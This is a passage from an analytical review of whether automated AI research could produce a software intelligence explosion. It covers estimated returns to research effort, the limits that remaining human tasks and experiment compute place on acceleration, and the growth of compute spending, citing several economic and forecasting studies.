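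A subtler version of the problem arises with algorithms that help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team put pretraining progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to bigger computers, since each increase in scale makes new improvements usable.

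A laboratory that stopped adding hardware would probably have a lower r than the estimates suggest, because it could no longer count on the next increase in scale to make new algorithms worthwhile. It would still keep the gains it had already made, and the frontier is now so large that there may be useful discoveries left to make at its present scale.

Other omissions push estimates down. Most estimates measure pretraining and ignore post-training, the later training that makes a model better at following instructions, reasoning and using tools. They also leave out improvements in the software that lets a model use those tools. The gap between the threefold and tenfold figures above suggests that these omissions might be large, and they may have become more important recently. Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but they note that progress may have accelerated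 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Training efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure, since the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently finished models run. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. No one knows whether r is similar for training efficiency and running efficiency.

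Counting researchers can distort estimates of r in either direction. Chan and colleagues say Ho and Whitfill counted the unique authors in a field, whereas Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, but either count can include too little or too much. A count limited to language research misses relevant work in neighbouring fields. Transformers, for instance, use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. A count of all AI papers would include many that never contributed to language models. Including research that grows faster than the rest of the count lowers the estimate of r, and including research that grows more slowly raises it.

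Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true r is higher than their estimate from AI company data. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' staff and compute, so including them would reduce the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. This argument assumes that academic research contributes a lot to the frontier. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that it may not, because algorithms from outside the major companies may not work at the scale of frontier models.

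Even a perfect list of names would not measure research effort exactly. A company that doubles its staff in a year may not hire people as productive as its existing staff, a problem that Erdil and colleagues raise about research spending in general. Effective effort then grows more slowly than headcount, so an estimate of r based on headcount comes out too low. But if AI systems already do a good part of the coding and the estimate leaves them out, effort has grown faster than headcount suggests and r comes out too high.

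### Why the estimated λ is 1.40

Chan and colleagues illustrate a hard takeoff with a λ of 1.40, an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields. This exceeds the limit of 1 that duplication implies. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic.

The main reason is a shortage of data. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating λ, β and the productivity constant together requires at least four observations of software quality, even if the data contain no noise. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate per field, which constrains the ratio of the exponents but not their individual values, so those values depend heavily on the range assumed at the start of the analysis. They hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

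A more worrying possibility is that the estimate of λ is above 1 because the input measure leaves out some research effort. Suppose total effort, including compute and ideas from other fields, grows 1.4 times as fast as the number of papers. If the true λ is 1, an estimate based only on paper counts would be 1.4, and r would be 40% too high. There is too little data to tell whether this has happened or the estimate simply reflects the starting assumptions, but a λ above 1 is at least a reason to check for missing inputs before trusting r.

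Even with long records, the returns to research effort can be hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues propose testing whether a measure of research effort explains progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. They report that often no measure passes. A measure can fail this test even if research does contribute to progress, because software quality and research effort both tend to rise fairly smoothly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of effort from the passage of time.

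### Below or above the threshold

The best argument that r is below 1 relies on the estimates with the most relevant inputs. When Ho and Whitfill count both staff and compute at a leading company, they get 0.96, even for a period when hardware was expanding quickly. The estimate for Stockfish, whose progress is much easier to measure than that of language models, is 0.83. If some gains in language models depended on increasing scale, r would be lower still once hardware stopped growing. AI would also add only labour, and on Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption, holding compute fixed cuts each of their estimates to a third. This lowers even the 1.9 for language models to about 0.6.

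This last step depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The step reduces the effect of additional AI labour on research effort but does not make ideas harder to find, so someone could accept it in full and still think that r, for people and compute together, is well above 1.

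Those who think r is above 1 can point out that all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from paper counts are above 1. Most estimates also leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has occurred. The worked example gives an r of 2 if it uses the tenfold figure for all stages of development, and research effort would have to grow tenfold a year to bring r back to 1. Eth and Davidson conclude from the historical record that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Stockfish may also be a poor guide, because one open-source project has a narrower range of possible improvements than AI as a whole. Even Stockfish's progress jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, so a mature program can still benefit from a new approach.

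For people and compute growing together, the evidence seems to put r near 1, but values of 0.5 or 2 remain quite plausible. A central estimate of 0.96 or 1.26 gives little support to either side, because replacing one reasonable measure of progress or effort with another changes r by more than either estimate's distance from 1. The case for a low return to labour alone is stronger, but it depends on an assumption about compute that the historical data do not settle. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude and that this is the largest source of uncertainty in his model.

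### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical work on the same records will help much, and they propose experiments instead. The most direct one would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and record how much each improves the software. In ordinary data, companies with more compute also have more researchers and probably better ones, so it is hard to tell which of these caused their progress. Random assignment would remove that correlation. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress as the others, plentiful AI labour on fixed hardware could keep improving the software. If they made only about a tenth as much, the historical estimates of r would greatly exaggerate what labour could do alone.

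They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Researchers with small budgets might find many improvements that are useless at the frontier, and a comparison on small models alone would miss this. Further experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, and if people have to supply the data, a feedback loop in algorithms would be weaker than the past rate of progress suggests. Ho and Whitfill add that AI systems could improve the data by filtering it, checking answers or generating new problems, so even this result would not rule out an explosion.

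The biggest practical obstacle is that testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. Laboratories could replace the human researchers in the experiment with AI agents, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The last answer would give a rough estimate of λ. If managers expected progress to be 1.6 times as fast, λ would be about 0.7.

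A single experiment of this kind would not measure r. It would show how progress responds to more people or compute today, but β describes how much harder improvements become as researchers find the earlier ones. Measuring β would require repeating the experiment with the same budgets over several generations of software and checking how quickly the gains shrink.

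## Research tasks that still need people

Even a high r does not guarantee acceleration, because better AI must also increase research effort. If some research tasks still need people, that effort may grow far more slowly than the supply of AI labour.

### Complements and weak links

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, writing code and deciding which experiments to run, and AI multiplies the output of code by ten without improving the decisions. The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, research needs code and decisions in fixed proportions, and the extra code is useless. Research output rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of one limits total research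 output. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited code would only double research output.

The decisions also become more valuable. With σ at 0.5, their share of the research's value rises from half to 91%, because they are now scarce relative to code. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth take up more of it.

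Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until people do almost nothing. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and machines cannot make those tasks cheaper. They also warn against expecting too much from one fast-improving input, noting that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth.

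Tasks that limit the whole in this way are "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to measure how much they have mattered. By its preliminary estimate, at least 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. But the estimate assumes that σ is 0.3, and it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for the record of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti call this step a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

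In one calculation, AI does everything that software now does, about 2% of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output rises by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If AI does the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output rises by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3. The gains are small partly because σ is low and partly because the calculation assumes that workers whose tasks disappear do not move to the tasks that remain, an assumption that matters a good deal for research.

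### Capability and efficiency

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model of AI research has a separate quantity for each of these factors. Tadepalli splits AI progress in two instead of counting research effort as a single total, because mediocre researchers, however many, might not replace one genius.

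Capability, α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the hardware that runs finished models. The amount of hardware is fixed, and multiplying it by efficiency gives the supply of AI labour, X, measured in human researchers. The laboratory also has a fixed staff of L people, and it assigns people and AI to tasks to produce the most research.

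The split differs slightly from everyday usage. If a model gets better at writing a kind of code it can already write, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency. This means quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a single task, so one excellent attempt is worth some number of adequate ones.

Unlimited AI labour would not make research output unlimited, because people would still have to do the remaining share of tasks, 1−α. They could leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the others. With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task would have ten times as many people as before. The abundance of everything else would multiply total output by a further (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is 1 when σ is close to 0 and 10 when σ is 0.5. Multiplying the two factors gives the upper limit:

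maximum research capacity = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 10 times the human level as σ approaches 0, 100 times when σ is 0.5, and about 370 times when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Tadepalli points out that nobody has estimated σ for AI labour and human researchers. The 0.61 figure comes from a model of the whole economy.

When the supply of AI labour is limited, output stays below this maximum. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 to show research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

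| Share of tasks automated | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, a laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks will stay at 90%. It gains a lot when its AI labour rises from 10 to 100 times its human staff, much less from the next tenfold increase, and almost nothing after that, because people still have to do the last tenth of the tasks. This is the Baumol effect again, and it would stop the acceleration however cheap AI labour became.

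Capability without efficiency fails for a less familiar reason, which is that the hardware can run only so much AI labour, and each newly automated task takes some of it away from the others. If AI labour is ten times the staff, going from 50% to 90% automation triples research capacity, because AI takes over tasks that had too few people. Going from 90% to 99% adds nothing. By then a task assigned to AI gets no more labour than a task assigned to people, so some people return to automated work, and total capacity is the staff plus the AI labour, or 11 times the staff alone. Aghion and Jones's chapter describes the same effect in the wider economy, where automation spreads a given stock of machines more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since without them the number of automated researchers never rises and progress eventually slows.

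### Two conditions for acceleration

To turn these limits into growth rates, Tadepalli lets a general level of AI technology, A, drive both kinds of progress. AI labour grows in proportion to A^η (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). Combined with the law of motion, this gives two rates of return:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

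Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the human-limited maximum doubles for the same increase in effort. In the long run, loop strength is the smaller of the two, so acceleration can sustain itself only if both are above 1.

In this model, an explosion is possible even though the human-only share never reaches zero, as long as the share shrinks towards zero fast enough. It must shrink faster when σ is lower, because a given fall in the share then raises the maximum by less. A 1% fall raises the maximum by about 2% when σ is 0.5, but by only 1% when σ is close to 0.

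### Time horizons as a measure of the automated share

Efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates come from training and share the remaining weight equally. The average is a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing it by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

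That is very close to the threshold, and reasonable changes to the calculation move it above or below. One of the four estimates, 0.09 a year, covers only gains that do not depend on scale. Leaving it out raises efficiency returns to 1.26. Dividing by the combined growth of staff and experimental compute, 1.15 a year, lowers them to 0.80.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, the automated share is the share of working hours that people spend on those shorter tasks.

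Among METR's timed tasks, the share of hours falls off above four hours roughly as a power of task length, with an exponent of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of whatever work remains (1 − 2^(−1.31)). Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop contributing on fixed hardware. With σ at 0.61 and research effort growing at 0.86 a year, the result is:

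capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

On these figures, software progress alone would shrink the share of work that only people can do by nearly 70% a year. If people still had to do half the work in a laboratory, they would have to do 16% of it a year later and 5% after two years.

The weakest part of this calculation is the step from task length to the automated share. Only 15 of the timed tasks took longer than four hours and none took longer than 18.5, so applying the exponent to projects of weeks or months means extrapolating far beyond the data. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers the exponent to 0.52 and capability returns to 1.4. Setting σ to 0 while keeping the original exponent also lowers capability returns to about 1.4. The condition still holds under either change alone, but both together reduce capability returns to about 0.5.

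How long a task takes may also be a poor guide to its difficulty. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide which of two training runs should get the available chips, and this method would count that decision as having been automated long ago. Unlike such a decision, METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and require little outside context.

### What the simulation found

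Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Efficiency was the only obstacle in 37% of draws, capability was the only obstacle in 7%, and both were obstacles in another 7%. The capability baseline of 3.45 is somewhat high compared with the median draw of 2.01, because the ranges for σ and the exponent extend further below their baselines than above them.

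Tadepalli says that the 49% figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure depends on how wide the ranges are and how much weight each source gets, and no data support those choices precisely. The measurements are noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which might prevent an explosion even if both conditions held, and the full automation of research, which might make one easier.

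Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This result is more robust because growth in research effort divides both returns and so does not affect the comparison. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over the outcome. Complementarity is central to the argument that research will stay slow, but it rarely determines the outcome in this model because automation usually proceeds fast enough that the need for human work does not hold research back. This conclusion depends on time horizons being a good measure of automation.

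### When the human share keeps shrinking

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. The best reply to these economists accepts that tasks are complements but denies that people will remain necessary for the tasks they do now. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, so forecasts should focus on the speed of automation.

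The economists' models partly support this. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth in effective research effort, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating a fifth of the remaining work each year raises the human-limited maximum by 56% a year. If AI eventually did every task, the human limit would disappear regardless of σ. But full automation removes only one of Tadepalli's two conditions. The efficiency condition remains, and it is closer to failing.

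Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run possibilities. Machines may take over every task by some date, after which growth explodes. A fixed share of tasks, such as 5%, may never be automated, in which case growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it, as in Tadepalli's model, and then either outcome is possible. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, based on past American automation, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. AI research is moving much faster, but even there, rapid automation of the first 90% of tasks is little evidence of whether the last 5% will ever be automated.

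### Judgement and the choice of problem

The usual candidates for that last 5% are research judgement and the choice of problem. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers inverting matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI agents' "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could become the bottleneck.

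There is little direct evidence about which research tasks still need people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They find that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and provide much less evidence about generating or prioritising ideas. They cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and sometimes outperformed human experts. This counts against the view that judgement is beyond AI, but someone had already supplied the two ideas and defined success, and a benchmark would soon show which was better. Researchers deciding whether to spend a year on a new direction have to do both themselves, without a quick test of their choice.

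People may also keep some tasks for reasons other than skill. Large training runs need someone to watch for signs of failure and intervene immediately, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues report only limited data on how well AI does this. They add that as AI takes over more of the process, people could shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. This would create new human tasks as old ones disappeared, which Tadepalli's model cannot represent because its set of tasks is fixed.

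Software could improve very quickly for a while even if some research tasks always needed people. Suppose that AI suddenly takes over 95% of research, that the other 5% is choosing problems and can never be automated, and that AI labour is practically unlimited. With σ at 0.5, research effort rises up to 400-fold. If λ is 0.8, β is 1 and software quality would double in 4.5 months at today's effort, the next seven doublings take under five months instead of 48 years. The software would then be 128 times as good, but its growth rate would be slightly below today's and still falling, so returns are bounded in this case.

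The 400-fold figure requires everyone who used to write code or run experiments to be just as good at choosing problems. If none of them could move to that work, as in the calculations by Jones and Tonetti, effort would rise only 20-fold and the same seven doublings would take more than four years. Real laboratories probably fall between these two cases. Some engineers would make good research leads, but people who argue that judgement is hard to automate generally assume that it is also rare among humans. The rarer it is, the closer a laboratory comes to the slower case. AI that chose problems better than the best human researchers would remove this limit, but Tadepalli acknowledges that the model represents such an advance only as a gain in efficiency on one task.

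## Compute for experiments and training

Even an AI system that chose research problems as well as the best people would have to test its ideas. Theory rarely predicts how a change to a training method will affect a large model, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Each comparison requires computing power, and a change that helps a small model may do little for a frontier model. A laboratory that gained a million automated researchers but no new hardware could therefore have far more ideas than it could test.

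Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection before arguing against it. Extra researchers could at first get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments. Once the experiments were as good as possible, the number of chips would limit how fast research could go. Since ideas get harder to find, each further improvement would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

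### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference compute. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely cluster size (40,000 to 100,000 chips) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip.

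In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company and period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
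| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. They also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The other 90% paid for synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments at various scales.

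The shares of spending that go to compute and labour indicate roughly how much a little more of either would help. They do not indicate what would happen if labour became a thousand times more plentiful, so a large share for compute does not prove that compute is a bottleneck.

### A thousand times more labour

The answer depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. Economists usually combine two such inputs with this formula, shown here with equal weights:

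research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. The table starts with one unit of each input and keeps compute fixed.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour | Effect of another 1% of labour after the 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.001% |
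| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 32 | No limit | 0.5% |
| 2 | 266 | No limit | 0.97% |

With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour raises effort 1.8-fold, and the 1,000-fold increase raises it only slightly more. With σ at 2, the abundant labour substitutes for most of the compute.

The last column matters most for acceleration, because loop strength is r multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% improvement in software. Suppose r is 1.5 and AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. At the start, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort in every row, so loop strength is 0.75. After the 1,000-fold increase in labour, loop strength is about 1.5 if σ is 2, but only about 0.2 if σ is 0.8. On fixed hardware, the extra labour has to come from more efficient software, because any chips a laboratory reassigns to running AI researchers are no longer available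 for experiments.

Forethought reports that estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these values would cap AI software progress at 2 to 100 times its present speed. Epoch AI researchers had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a cap of about five times.

Forethought gives good reasons not to apply these estimates directly to AI. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how progress would change if an AI company replaced every median employee with someone as good as the best. Their median guess was that progress would be six times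 as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a washing machine factory would surely gain less from the same improvement in its staff.

Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and says the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference seems to matter sooner than that. When labour has grown 1,000-fold, effort is 10 times its starting level if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1. Another 1% of labour raises effort by 0.2% in the first case and 0.5% in the second, so loop strength differs by a factor of 2.5 well before output approaches its limit.

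### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Their regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the stated periods add up to only 25.

The method assumes that a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of compute and labour that will produce the research it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the laboratory should buy more compute per employee, and the size of the increase gives σ. For example, if the relative price of compute halves, a 41% rise in compute per employee implies that σ is 0.5, while a quadrupling implies that it is 2.

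One version of the analysis uses labour and raw compute as the inputs. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data), which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

The other version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its frontier models. This gives a σ of −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not speed up research without more experiments.

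The same purchases support opposite conclusions because computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computation falls tenfold while the frontier training run grows 1,000-fold, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. Suppose a laboratory also spends a growing share of its budget on compute. In the first version, which uses the price of computation, the laboratory is switching to the cheaper input. In the second, which uses the cost of a frontier experiment, it is spending more on an input whose price has risen faster than wages, which suggests that staff cannot replace that input.

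Whitfill and Wu changed the sample and methods to see how stable the results were.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

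The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a different calculation of compute prices lowers the first estimate to below 1. So even the more optimistic version does not establish that labour can replace compute without limit.

Adding the size of training runs to the regression lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right input, the estimate should not have changed. This favours the version with frontier experiments, though the evidence is only suggestive, since both versions could be wrong.

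The second version relies most on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at all four companies. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments never changes in their data. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. A fraction of one third is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. An error in this fraction would affect the estimate of σ only if the true fraction changed over time.

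The share of research and development compute that goes to final training runs seems to change. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

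### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

Whitfill and Wu also derive the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1, so a weight of one third requires an r above 3. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes further percentage gains easier. In that case, even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

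These conditions assume that the supply of experiments stays fixed while software improves. Forethought objects that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability, so both research inputs double. Total effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and loop strength equals r.

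Whether better algorithms can make up for limited experiment compute depends on which experiments are useful. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and its frontier training run takes 100. It can run ten full-scale tests. After software efficiency doubles, training a model as good as the old one takes 50 units, so the laboratory could run 20 tests at the old level of capability. But it will probably use the improvement to train a better model, again with 100 units, and a full-scale test of the next idea will also take 100. The laboratory can still run only ten full-scale tests, because better algorithms have raised the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier run in the same proportion.

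The truth may lie between these two cases. Let q be the percentage by which the number of useful experiments rises when software quality rises by 1%. In Forethought's argument q is 1, and in the example above it is zero. If σ is below 1 and AI labour grows in proportion to software quality, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and loop strength approaches q times r. If r is 1.5, acceleration can continue only if q is above about 0.67, which means each doubling of software quality would have to multiply the number of useful experiments by at least 1.6.

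Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They consider it unclear whether experiments need this.

### Getting by with fewer or smaller experiments

Researchers already use very small training runs to predict some results at large scale. If runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs gave accurate answers, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments once rather than making it keep growing.

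For acceleration to continue, the smallest informative experiment would have to keep shrinking relative to the frontier. With q at 0.67, ten doublings of software quality require about 100 times as many useful experiments. Researchers who now need tests at 1% of frontier scale would then have to learn as much from tests at 0.01%. AI might manage this by extrapolating better from small runs, but gains that appear only at large scale, such as those from the transformer, would be especially hard to detect that way.

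The past decade offers some evidence against a strict limit. Forethought notes that frontier training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. If these experiments limited the rate of algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero combined with a need for full-scale tests. It is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because some of the measured progress may have depended on growing scale.

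AI researchers could also get more from the same compute by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising runs early, catching bugs before a run starts and keeping chips busy between jobs. If experiments use 20% of a chip's theoretical capacity, even perfect scheduling and code can yield only a fivefold improvement. Choosing better experiments has no such clear limit, but researchers would have to keep getting better at it as the remaining ideas got harder to find.

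Some research needs few large experiments, such as improving the software through which a finished model uses tools, or using a model's own output to produce better training data. Forethought argues that a bottleneck in one kind of research would not matter if another kind could reach superintelligence by itself, since laboratories would move their effort to the most productive kind. This argument is the best reason to doubt estimates based on past purchases, which reflect how laboratories did research when labour was scarce. But one of these approaches would have to keep working over many doublings of software quality without large training runs, and there is no direct evidence yet that any of them can.

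Training compute may also limit how much a better algorithm helps. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the laboratory gets more compute. They also suggest that laboratories might get around this limit. Laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. If they expected compute to stop growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

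Despite its list of replies, Forethought's overall estimate is only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

### Limits on chips, power and capital

If returns are low, continued rapid progress depends on growth in compute, which has been very fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so for a while the leading developers could increase their compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of it. After that, Epoch AI argues, the whole buildout would have to accelerate for them to sustain that pace. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, and accelerating it further would require dramatic economic changes.

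If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and each dollar buys 40% more computation every year, spending has to rise about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, annual spending of $1 trillion would reach about $13 trillion in three years, roughly two-fifths of the annual output of the US economy. Revenue from AI could pay for part of this, but the stock of chips can hardly keep growing this fast into the 2030s unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

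Data centres also need electricity and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. This is less than a tenth of one year's capital spending, so opposition has not yet slowed total spending much, though sites with enough power may get harder to find.

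### Time horizons when compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. Becker works at METR. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which follows the same law of motion as software quality. Experimental compute is the only research input, so AI labour cannot speed up research, and a software intelligence explosion is ruled out by assumption.

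If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the model gives:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

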